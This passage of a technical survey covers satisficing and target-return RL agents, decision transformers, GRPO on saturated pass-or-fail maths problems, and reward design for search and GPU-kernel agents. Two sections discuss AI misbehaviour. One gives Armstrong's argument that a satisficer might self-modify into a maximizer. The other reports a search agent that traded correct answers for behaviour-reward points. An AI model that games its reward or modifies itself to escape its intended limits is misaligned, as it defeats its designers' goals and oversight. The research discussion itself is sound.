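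In the simulations with an initial level of 1.0, the adjustable version had lower regret than both the fixed version and SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup>, a satisficing method that switches to a standard maximizing method when no option looks good enough. Ordinary RS also had lower regret than SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup> when the level was between the best two options. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that their adjustment is optimal, and they tested it only on payoffs of 0 or 1 with probabilities that never change.

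Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also suggest looking for an attainable level by running several agents at once, each with a different level. If the agent with a level of 0.6 succeeds and the one with 0.7 fails, the value of the best option is probably between the two.

The aspiration level also affects how readily an agent returns to options it has abandoned. Shinriki and colleagues show that RS makes the same choices as an agent that estimates each option's payoff as a weighted average of its past results and the aspiration level. The smaller an option's share of past trials, the more weight the level gets. In one experiment, the level was 0.6 and the options paid off 20% and 80% of the time. The agent had to alternate between them for 100 trials and could then choose freely. It stopped choosing the worse option, but its estimate for that option drifted back towards 0.6. After 1,000 trials, the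 50 trials of the worse option would make up 5% of the total, giving an estimate of about 0.58.

This has no effect while the better option's average exceeds the level. If that average later fell below 0.6, however, the agent would soon try the abandoned option again, so an agent that has settled can resume its search.

### Targets in deep reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) extends RS from bandit problems, where the agent's choices do not affect what it can do next, to tasks with many steps. The new method, RS<sup>2</sup>, works with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the expected return from each action in each state. Since the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, RS<sup>2</sup> replaces the share of trials with an estimate of how often the agent has chosen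 an action in similar states.

The designer sets one target for the whole episode, and the agent works out an aspiration level for each state:

$$R(s) = \beta R_G + (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a), \qquad \beta = \frac{R_G - V_G}{R_G}.$$

*R*<sub>G</sub> is the target, *V*<sub>G</sub> is the average return over recent episodes, and max *Q* is the estimate for the best action. The weight β stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 195, recent episodes averaged 78, and the best action has an estimate of 50. Then β is 0.6 and the level is 137. Every action's estimate is well below that level, so the agent explores widely. Once the average return reaches 195, β is 0 and the level equals the best estimate, so the agent favours the action with that estimate.

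Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS<sup>2</sup> on a version of Cart Pole with a limit of 200 steps and a target of 195. They also used a navigation task called Pyramid, in which the agent makes six moves and ends in one of 49 final states. Only one of those states gives a reward, and the target was to reach it every time. They compared RS<sup>2</sup> with an ordinary DQN and a DQN that received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, averaging 100 runs of each.

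On Cart Pole, Tsuboya and colleagues report that RS<sup>2</sup> had higher returns than both alternatives throughout and improved especially fast early on. On Pyramid, it did well whether the rewarded state was easy or hard to reach, with the clearest advantage in the hard version. It explored distant states actively for about 50,000 episodes and then narrowed its search. By episode 100,000, its average return was 0.8. The agent with the bonus took until about episode 200,000 to reach a similar return and still had not narrowed its search.

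Part of that contrast comes from the settings. Both comparison agents took a random action 10% of the time throughout the Pyramid task, so they kept exploring even after they succeeded. A comparison agent that took fewer random actions over time would have been a stronger test, and Tsuboya and colleagues used such a schedule on Cart Pole.

These experiments also provide little evidence about agents that stop short of what they could achieve, because both targets were at or close to the maximum. With a Cart Pole target of 100, RS<sup>2</sup> would cut back its exploration while the pole was still falling, on average, halfway through an episode. It might still improve, because the network still learns to estimate the highest achievable return and the agent still favours the best action it knows. The target controls how much the agent explores, and meeting it gives the agent no reason to put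 in less effort.

### Aiming for exactly the target

Some researchers have designed agents that aim for an expected return equal to a target. If the target is 10 apples, a maximizer picks as many as it can, a satisficer accepts any number from 10 up, and one of these agents picks 10 on average.

Aspiration-based Q-learning mixes actions to meet its target on average. If the target is 10 apples, and one action leads to 4 on average and another to 12, the agent takes the second with 75% probability. In a longer task, the agent also has to update its target along the way. Simply subtracting each reward from the target can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance.

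Suppose the target is 10 apples, the first step yields either 14 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent can pick up to 8 more only if it got 2. If it gets 14, the remaining target is −4, which it can't reach because it can't give apples back. If it gets 2, the remaining target is 8, so it picks 8 more. Its total is therefore either 14 or 10, and the average of 12 overshoots the target.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, avoid this by planning for both outcomes in advance. In this example, the lowest and highest possible averages are 8 and 12, so a target of 10 is halfway between them. After either outcome, the agent aims halfway between the lowest and highest totals still possible, so it collects no more apples after 14 and 4 more after 2. The totals are 14 and 6, which average 10. Neither total is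 10, because the method controls the average and not the result of each episode.

Their algorithm guarantees that the expected total falls within a chosen range, or within a chosen set when the target covers several quantities. For example, an instruction to buy 10 pieces of fruit for at most €1 each limits both the number of pieces and the cost. The guarantee holds only if the target is attainable, the model of the environment is known, the number of states is finite, and the agent can never return to an earlier state. Many policies can meet the same target, so the designer can also favour actions that make the total less variable or have fewer side effects.

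Agents that have to learn their estimates have done worse. One version of aspiration-based Q-learning uses a fixed fraction instead of a target. At every step, the agent aims for a value that fraction of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. This makes the total hard to predict. If the agent first chooses whether to enter an orchard and then how many of 20 apples to pick, a fraction of one half gives 5 apples on average, because the agent enters only half the time and then picks half the apples.

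Agents with an explicit target gave promising results on repeated bandit problems, but not always in the intended way. Early in training, they underestimated their future rewards, so they took the best actions at the start of each episode and overshot the target. Later in training, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode, which brought the average back down. The average return alone would not reveal this behaviour.

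Results were less reliable on small navigation tasks, and one version did poorly even in an empty room where the agent only had to find the exit. Planning for each outcome worked worse than simple subtraction unless the value estimates were accurate. An ordinary Q-learning agent can choose well even if all its estimates are too low, as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but an agent that has to average exactly 10 also needs accurate estimates. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that learning can work when there is a single quantity to control.

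### Whether a satisficer would remain one

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to satisficing as a way to make powerful agents less extreme. If an agent can modify itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to achieve at least its target. A satisficer with a target of 10 apples is indifferent between stopping at 10 and picking more, so it can accept becoming a maximizer that picks 1,000 and thus certainly meets the target.

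An agent has a stronger incentive to modify itself if it is unsure whether it will meet its target, because it then has a reason to aim above the target or build a more capable successor. But if self-modification is risky or takes a lot of resources, a satisficer that already meets its target has a reason not to modify itself.

Those who favour exact targets reply that an agent with a target of 10 apples would miss it by collecting 1,000, just as it would by collecting none, so becoming a maximizer would defeat the agent's own goal. Dima and colleagues add that, under their algorithm, even an agent that starts with a goal of "at least this much" can end up avoiding the maximum. The target range can shrink as the agent passes it from one step to the next, until it excludes the highest possible value.

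An agent can meet its target exactly on average and still behave in extreme ways. For example, it could meet a target of 10 apples by picking 1,000 with a probability of 1% and none otherwise. The target alone would allow this plan, though Dima and colleagues' preference for less variable totals would count against it. The agents in the experiments above could not modify themselves, so the results do not test Armstrong's objection directly.

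### Agents that take a requested return

Decision transformers allow the user to choose a target after training. A decision transformer is a neural network that learns from recorded attempts at a task. For each step of a recording, the network receives the recent states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come in that attempt. It learns to predict the action that the recorded agent took. To use the trained network, someone requests a total return, and the agent subtracts each reward it receives from that request:

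$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} r_k.$$

If the target is 1,000 and the agent has collected 400 so far, the return-to-go is 600. When the return-to-go reaches 0, the agent should act like the recorded agents did when they had no more reward to come. In principle, a decision transformer therefore aims for exactly the target and stops collecting reward once it gets there. The idea does not require a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much smaller network that matched the decision transformer on most of a set of simulated movement tasks.

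When rewards depend on chance, requesting a high return can lead an agent to earn a low average. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a risky one earns 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Every recorded attempt that earned 10 used the risky action, so a network that has learned these recordings perfectly will take that action whenever someone requests 10, and will average 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that requesting a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

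In tests on some tasks, agents built to aim at a target return often miss it. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a decision transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, with a wide range of returns. They ran 100 episodes for each of several requested returns and tracked the return-to-go, which is the requested return minus the reward collected so far. It fell far below zero for every request, which means the robot passed the requested total and went on collecting reward.

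Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to the network's attention scores, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next action. The network gave most of its attention to the states and very little to the return-to-go, so it had learned to continue the movement in its input largely regardless of the return the user requested. Their modified network, which processes the return-to-go separately, reduced the average gap between requested and actual returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

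Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared several kinds of decision transformer, including the one by Tanaka and colleagues. They increased the requested return in steps of 100 and averaged 30 attempts for each request. They found a consistent gap between requested and actual returns. On Half Cheetah, the returns hardly changed with the request, so the robot was not easing off at its target, even though its input included the return it still had to earn.

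Some variants use estimates of each action's value to steer the network towards better actions. Yang and Zhang observe that this can raise the highest returns but make the agent worse at following requests for lower returns, because it pushes every request towards the highest-value actions. Their method adds a penalty when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty depends only on how the actions rank by value, so a network whose actions didn't depend on the request would also avoid the penalty. The rest of the training has to make the network adjust its actions to the request by the right amount.

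They report that their method follows requests more closely across a standard set of tasks. It also performed competitively on a version of Half Cheetah in which the robot must hold a given speed, although they changed only the requested return and did not retrain the network.

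## Training language models on pass-or-fail rewards

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics. A program checks the model's final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Once a model solves most of its training problems, the training algorithm GRPO provides little training signal, because it uses only differences in reward between answers to the same problem.

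### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Suppose a group contains *G* answers to one problem, of which *r* are right and *w* are wrong. The mean reward is *r*/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*rw*)/*G*. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - r/G}{\sqrt{rw}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{r}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - r/G}{\sqrt{rw}/G} = -\sqrt{\frac{r}{w}}.$$

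With four right answers and four wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven right and one wrong, they are +0.38 and −2.65, so a single failure among eight answers still produces a strong update. Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which brings these values a little closer to zero.

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, as it is when all eight answers are wrong. If training also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, only that penalty still affects the model, pulling it back towards the reference.

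How much a model can learn from a problem thus depends on how often its groups are mixed. For a success rate *p* and independent answers, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of a mixed group as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | *G* = 4 | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
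| 90% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Larger groups of answers are more likely to include a failure, but generating them takes a lot of computation. At a success rate of 99%, the model has to write 69 answers for an even chance of getting at least one wrong.

### Training only on solved problems

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang and colleagues compared several ways to learn from problems that the original model had already solved eight times out of eight. They used about 4,300 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The main experiments used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each model went through the problems twice, generating answers to each problem in groups of eight. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

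| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Imitating a larger model's solutions | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with more random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The models still learned something from ordinary GRPO, probably because they sometimes failed on these problems during training. At a success rate of 95%, about 43 of the 128 groups in each training batch would contain a failure. Each failure would receive a large negative advantage, and what the model learned from it could carry over to other problems. The 4B model's score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder test, rose from 13.13 to 27.40.

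The most effective change was to put failures into the saturated groups. Yang and colleagues made two of the eight answers deliberately wrong. The model wrote these two itself, after being told to solve the problem like a student with one subtle, plausible misconception, reason consistently from it and finish with an incorrect answer. With six right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73.

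Across three runs on the smaller model, ordinary GRPO averaged 29.38 and the version with wrong answers averaged 32.04, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.60, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The evidence from other models is weaker. The 4B model's average rose, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 27.40 to 25.52. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose only from 24.97 to 25.63, and the score on one instruction-following test fell by 5 points.

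The method also helped when only some of the training problems were saturated. With 40% saturated problems, the average rose from 37.97 to 39.78.

How the wrong answers are produced affects the results. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer of a correct solution. This restores the difference in reward, but it also penalizes the sound reasoning before the altered answer. Both models scored below their untrained levels, at 27.70 and 33.38. In another version, the model received the start of a solution and had to continue it to a wrong answer chosen in advance. The averages were 30.29 and 37.31, better than ordinary GRPO for the small model and worse for the larger one.

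### Rewarding every correct answer

Adding imaginary zero rewards to a saturated group restores the advantages without adding any wrong answers. With *k* zeros, each of the *G* correct answers gets an advantage of √(*k*/*G*), or 0.61 for three zeros and a group of eight. Three zeros helped Yang and colleagues' small model but hurt the larger one. They also tried one, two, eight and a random number of zeros on the larger model. Every version did worse than ordinary GRPO, and eight zeros gave the lowest average, 32.36.

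They point out that padding makes the advantages larger without giving the model any information about which answers are better. This can do harm because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. If a model reinforced all its answers equally, each as often as it gives them, the changes would cancel out on average. When it reinforces only correct answers, probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, but a model that succeeds 99% of the time has little probability left to move. The rest of the update is random and favours whichever eight solutions the model happened to write. As the success rate approaches 100%, the useful part of the update shrinks but the random part does not.

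Padding may have affected the two models differently because a weaker model is more likely to have got eight out of eight by luck, which would leave more real failures for padding to reduce. The larger model had also gained more from ordinary GRPO, so random updates could undo more of its progress. Yang and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they tried only two and three zeros on the small model.

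Another way to keep saturated groups from producing zero advantages is to stop comparing answers with the group mean. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, used a fixed baseline instead:

$$A = 2r - 1,$$

where *r* is now the reward of a single answer. A correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group does. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. Its accuracy before training was 25.5%.

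| Answers per group | Group mean as baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

These are averages over seven runs, or five for the fixed baseline with groups of eight. The striking result for groups of four has little to do with solved problems, because the fixed baseline mostly helped the model with problems it could not yet solve reliably. In one run with the group mean, 55% of the groups contained only wrong answers and 14.5% only right ones. With a fixed baseline, training on an all-wrong group makes every answer in it less likely. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in a future group will be right.

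Part of the gain may also have come from learning to give answers in the expected form or length. When Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 of the test questions, the untrained model averaged 81.4% correct. It averaged 85.3% after training with the group mean and 93.2% after training with the fixed baseline, a much smaller gap than in the main comparison. On the harder MATH-500, the fixed baseline did worse than the group mean with groups of eight, averaging 29.3% over three runs against 32.3%.

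The fixed baseline has the same weakness as padding on saturated problems. It gives each answer in a group of eight correct ones an advantage of +1, just as padding with eight zeros does. That amount of padding performed worst on Yang and colleagues' larger model.

### Making the model fail more often

A designer can also change how the model reaches its answers so that it naturally gets more of them wrong. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, did this by having the model continue from its own mistakes. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a larger one. It wrote 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and 82.6% of the answers were right. It made no mistakes on 2,455 problems, between one and seven on 2,147, and eight or more on the remaining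 2,898.

For each of the 2,147 nearly solved problems, Kim and colleagues took one wrong answer and cut it off at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length. The model then tried to finish the solution from each of these prefixes. The longer the prefix, the less often the model reached a correct answer. For each problem, the researchers kept the prefix with the success rate closest to 50% and trained the model to continue from there, with the usual reward for a correct final answer. A group of 16 answers contains eight failures on average at a 50% success rate, compared with fewer than one at 95%.

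They compared this with ordinary training on several sets of problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, which the models attempted without prefixes.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 from MATH | 40.9% |
| 2,147 nearly solved | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147 with failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,898 with more frequent mistakes | 41.7% |
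| 2,898 with more frequent mistakes, plus failure prefixes | 42.3% |
| 2,147 new ones with a success rate near 50% | 44.0% |

The second and third rows show a plateau on problems the model could mostly solve. The fourth row uses the same problems, reward and group size as the third, but accuracy rises by almost 4 points. This is strong evidence that the plateau came from a shortage of failures and that the model had not reached its limit.

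The choice of prefix did not need to be exact. Aiming for a success rate of 25% or 75% gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, respectively. Using the first half of every wrong answer as the prefix, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3%. The model eventually stopped improving on a fixed set of prefixes, but new prefixes from the improved model led to further gains.

Training on failure prefixes made the model better at recovering from a bad start but slightly more likely to abandon a good one. The method also needs at least one wrong answer to start from, so Kim and colleagues could not use it on the 2,455 problems the model had solved in all 128 attempts.

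Ordinary training on nearly solved problems produced almost no improvement in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it raised the average score of Yang and colleagues' 4B model by 3 points. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that normally doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, a single failure among 16 answers gets an advantage of −0.94 instead of −3.87. The two experiments also used different models and benchmarks.

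Another approach makes the model choose less predictable words. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, generated half of each group of answers in the usual way and half with a modified sampling rule. After a normal opening, the rule takes the model's most probable next tokens, removes those below a minimum probability, and picks one of the rest at random with equal chances. If three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% remain, each has a one-in-three chance of being picked. This leads the model to follow plausible lines of reasoning that it would normally almost never try.

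They trained the same two sizes of Qwen3 on the full MATH training set. On AIME 2025, the 4B model scored 21.5% before training, 26.6% after ordinary GRPO and 41.7% with the modified groups. The corresponding scores for the 1.7B model were 11.7%, 22.8% and 28.1%. The 4B model's answers grew to more than 1,800 tokens, versus about 1,200 under ordinary GRPO, so longer reasoning could account for some of its gain.

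Liang and colleagues argue that their mixed groups cannot lose their differences in reward as long as the two halves behave differently. They write the variance of the rewards in the whole group as

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_1 - \mu_2\right)^2,$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean rewards of the two halves and σ₁² and σ₂² their variances. If the four ordinary answers are right and one of the four unusual ones is wrong, the variance is 0.11. But if all four unusual answers are also right, it is zero, however much the solutions differ. The sampling rule makes failures more likely without guaranteeing them.

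Yang and colleagues tested this method on their saturated problems, with mixed results. It raised the small model's average score from 28.93 with ordinary GRPO to 30.91 but lowered the 4B model's from 38.74 to 36.79. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 17.35, below its untrained score of 22.98. The large gains in the original experiment may therefore have depended on the harder problems in the full MATH set, or on settings that suited those models.

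### Dropping solved problems or finding harder ones

The simplest response to a saturated problem is to leave it out. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely used way to do this, called dynamic sampling. The model answers more problems than a batch needs, and the program discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. Without this step, the share of fully solved problems kept rising during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update.

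Dynamic sampling keeps the updates from fading, but the model learns nothing from the dropped problems. The method also requires more answers as the model improves. With groups of eight answers and a success rate of 90% on every problem, the model has to attempt about 1.8 problems on average to get one mixed group. At 99%, it has to attempt about 13, which takes more than 100 answers. In the *DAPO* experiment, training reached the same performance sooner despite the extra answers. Generating them may not take much longer, because a few very long answers usually account for most of the waiting time in each batch.

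Later work has been more critical. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding uniform groups biases training towards a narrow range of medium difficulty. It proposes generating more answers to harder problems, so that the model is more likely to have an occasional success to learn from. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025), accuracy peaked at about step 75, after which training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. This does not match the procedure in *DAPO*, which removes whole groups and leaves mixed ones intact, so the cause of the result is unclear.

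Replacing solved problems with harder ones gives the model new failures to learn from. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty raised average accuracy to 44.0%, almost as much as failure prefixes did. The researchers took these problems from a harder collection, after testing the model to find the ones it solved about half the time. Failure prefixes don't require new problems, but they also require a lot of sampling, since the researchers have to find a rare mistake for each problem.

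If the new problems are too hard, all the answers are wrong and the advantages are zero again. Xia and colleagues address this by training a second model to write hints. When a whole group fails, this model uses one failed attempt and a reference solution to write a hint that does not give away the answer. A good hint raises the success rate toward 50%, where mixed groups are most common, whereas a failure prefix lowers a success rate that is too high.

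Hints can also let a model solve a problem without learning the skill involved. For example, a model that is told how to factor an expression may not learn to factor. Xia and colleagues therefore give the hint writer more reward if the resulting correct solutions would also have been fairly likely without the hint. They report that this method did better than ordinary GRPO and earlier methods that used hints.

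### A search agent that stalled below its target

A model can also stop improving under a pass-or-fail reward while it still gets most questions wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter language model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first version received a reward only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily until around step 2,000, then levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters.

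A lack of extra reward for better correct answers is an unlikely cause, because the agent was still failing too often. Verma's explanation is that the reward indicated whether an answer was right but gave no guidance on how to search. The agent often relied on its memory when it should have searched, and it had no direct incentive to refine a poor query or check an answer against the text it had found. Many groups also had uniform rewards, because the agent reliably succeeded on some questions and failed on others.

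Some of the problem came from the limit on the agent's turns, not from the reward. On questions that required several searches, the agent ran out of turns before it could finish. When Verma raised the limit to four turns and continued training, accuracy on these questions increased by about 15 percentage points.

Verma then gave partial credit by replacing the pass-or-fail score with F1, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "New York City" and the agent writes "New York", exact-match scoring gives 0 but F1 gives 0.8. This change, together with dynamic sampling and a different way of calculating advantages, kept training from collapsing and raised the plateau somewhat, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched.

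The next version also rewarded the agent for basing its answer on the text it had found, and penalized it for excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formed commands. Since these points did not depend on a correct answer, the agent could collect them while its answers got worse. Between steps 500 and 1,000, exact-match accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

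The final design ties the extra points to correctness:

$$\text{reward} = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,b, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

Here *F* is the F1 score and *b* is the total for the agent's search behaviour. The multiplier on *b* is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An agent with a completely wrong answer therefore gains nothing by searching well. Verma reports that the agent stopped trading correct answers for behaviour points. When Verma later trained the agent on F1 alone, it collapsed and made far too many searches, and Verma ended the run at about step 600.

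The trained agent overtook Search-R1 on some benchmarks but not overall.

| Benchmark | Verma's agent (4B) | Search-R1 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 58.7% |
| HotpotQA | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| NQ | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| PopQA | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Average | 28.2% | 33.9% |

The largest gap is on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things. Verma attributes the gap to the search index, which often failed to find the relevant facts. On MuSiQue, where a question can require several linked searches, this version of the agent answered no questions correctly.

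It is unclear how much the final reward contributed to these scores. The agent's results on TriviaQA and NQ match those Verma gives for an earlier run in which the only change was a more accurate description of the search tool. A later version, which also used a method to keep the agent's choices varied, averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per benchmark. Verma has not been able to explain the difference.

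## Training language models to write faster code

A correct answer to a mathematics problem leaves a model nothing to improve, but a correct program can still be slow. One example is a GPU kernel, a program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on thousands of pieces of data at once. Researchers check a kernel by comparing its output with that of a reference program on random inputs, so correctness provides a natural threshold. Speed has no obvious threshold, because a kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference may still be far from the fastest possible, and the designer of the reward rarely knows how fast that is.

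The reference is usually a short PyTorch program. In its ordinary mode, PyTorch runs one ready-made kernel after another, and each writes its result to memory for the next one to read. A custom kernel can save time by fusing (combining) several steps. The compiler torch.compile does some of this automatically, so it is a harder baseline to beat. Most of the experiments below use KernelBench, which has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 larger parts of neural networks (Level 3).

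### Milestones against a continuous reward

Dai and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a model that has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. A language model created most of their 6,000 training tasks by combining PyTorch operations, mostly in pairs. The agent could write, test and time kernels for up to 150 turns per attempt, and training lasted 150 updates.

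Their milestone reward gave each attempt between −1 and 3 points, and the top score required a runtime more than 5% shorter than both ordinary PyTorch's and torch.compile's. For comparison, they trained another agent with a continuous reward equal to torch.compile's runtime divided by the kernel's runtime, or −1 for an incorrect kernel. The table gives the results on KernelBench. The average speedups are geometric means over correct kernels only.

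| | Before training | Ratio reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 43.6% | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 27.2% | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Average speedup over ordinary PyTorch | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Average speedup over torch.compile | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.11 |

The highest milestone is a speedup of about 1.05 over torch.compile, but the agent trained on milestones averaged 2.11. A few extreme kernels can't account for that average. If most of the 247 correct kernels had stopped at 1.06, about 40 others would each have needed a speedup of 73, the largest in the paper's worked examples, to produce that average. The agent must therefore have gone well past the highest milestone on many tasks.

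The share of kernels that beat torch.compile is a somewhat unfair test of the ratio reward, because the top milestone rewards almost exactly that. The average speedup is a better test, since the milestones give no extra reward for speedups above 1.05. But the average is a geometric mean, which doesn't quite measure what the ratio reward encourages. Under the ratio reward, two kernels with speedups of 0.9 and 2.4 receive 3.3 points in total, more than the 3.0 points for two kernels with speedups of 1.5. Their geometric mean is lower, though, at 1.47. The agent trained with the ratio reward may therefore have done better on that reward than the table suggests.

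### Why the milestones may have worked better

Dai and colleagues argue that raw speedups are a poor measure of a kernel's quality, partly because of outliers. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix. The reference program writes out all the zeros and then does a complete matrix multiplication. The trained agent's kernel just multiplies each row of the full matrix by one number, and it runs 73.31 times as fast as torch.compile's version. This kernel earns 3 points under the milestones, whereas under the ratio reward it would earn about as much as 49 kernels with a speedup of 1.5.

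Outliers can also disrupt the training of the critic, which predicts the reward. Dai and colleagues pretrained their critic to minimize squared errors. If it predicts a reward of 2 and the attempt earns 73, the squared error is about 5,000, compared with 1 if the attempt earns 3. A few tasks like this could dominate the training and make the critic's predictions less accurate for ordinary tasks. They could have limited the outliers without steps by capping the ratio at 3 or taking its logarithm. They tested neither, so it is unclear whether the steps themselves helped.

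They also object that the ratio reward favours easy tasks. If an agent improves its kernel's speedup from 5 to 10 on an easy task and from 0.95 to 1.06 on a hard one, the ratio reward rises by 5 on the easy task and by 0.11 on the hard one. The milestone reward doesn't change on the easy task, but it rises from 2 to 3 on the hard one if the kernel there beats ordinary PyTorch both before and after the improvement. Training on milestones therefore concentrates on tasks where the agent does not yet beat the compiler.

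This explains the large difference in how many kernels beat torch.compile, but it explains the difference in average speed less well. The milestone agent beat torch.compile on an additional 36% of tasks. For those tasks alone to raise the average from 1.25 to 2.11, their kernels would have had to become about four times as fast, far more than the milestones required.

Such large gains are possible partly because kernels often improve in jumps. The kernel for the diagonal matrix is faster because it avoids the full multiplication, and no version of that idea gives a gain of only 6%. Another task multiplies 1,024 rows of input by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of weights, halves the results and adds up each row. The agent's version adds up the weights first, so it needs only one short calculation per row of input and runs 24.04 times as fast as torch.compile's version. On tasks like these, an agent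 looking for any way past the 5% mark may far exceed it.

The agent's written instructions made such jumps more likely by directing it to try changes to the algorithm first (estimated effect of more than 50%), then better use of the hardware (20–50%), and finally fine-tuning (less than 20%).

Jumps explain less of what happened on a task from ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks. The agent folded one operation into the weights of another, fused several steps and switched to a less precise number format that the GPU can process faster. Together, these changes gave a 3.59x speedup, and the agent probably did not need all of them to earn the top reward.

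The agent may have kept going because of its instructions. In the full instruction file, the 5% gain over torch.compile is only a minimum, and the goal is the best possible performance. The suggested schedule is one or two rounds to reach the minimum, three to five more to push for the maximum, and further rounds until the gains fade. Training gave the agent little reason to ignore this advice, since rewards were not discounted and extra turns did not reduce them.

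Both agents probably had the same instructions, in which case the instructions alone cannot explain why the milestone agent did better. The instructions were also not enough to make the original model write fast code without training. Its code averaged only 0.69 times the speed of torch.compile.

A safety margin against unlucky timings explains much less. In the earlier model of an agent with noisy results, a noise level of 0.1 justified a margin of 0.20 to 0.27, depending on how heavily effort was penalized, but the average margin here was above 1. Dai and colleagues also kept timing noise low by giving each timing job its own GPU, running every kernel a few times before measuring it, and averaging repeated measurements. However, predicting how a rewrite will affect speed is much harder than measuring runtime, and that uncertainty could justify a larger margin.

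Dai and colleagues compared one result for each reward and did not measure how much results vary between runs. The rewards differed in baseline as well as shape, since the milestones used two baselines and the ratio used only torch.compile. The researchers did not move the 5% threshold or add a higher one, so they could not see whether the agent's speedups would have changed with it. They also scored the fastest kernel from each run, so continuing to experiment after passing could raise the score but never lower it, even if the later kernels were slower or broken.

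### A plateau under a rising reward

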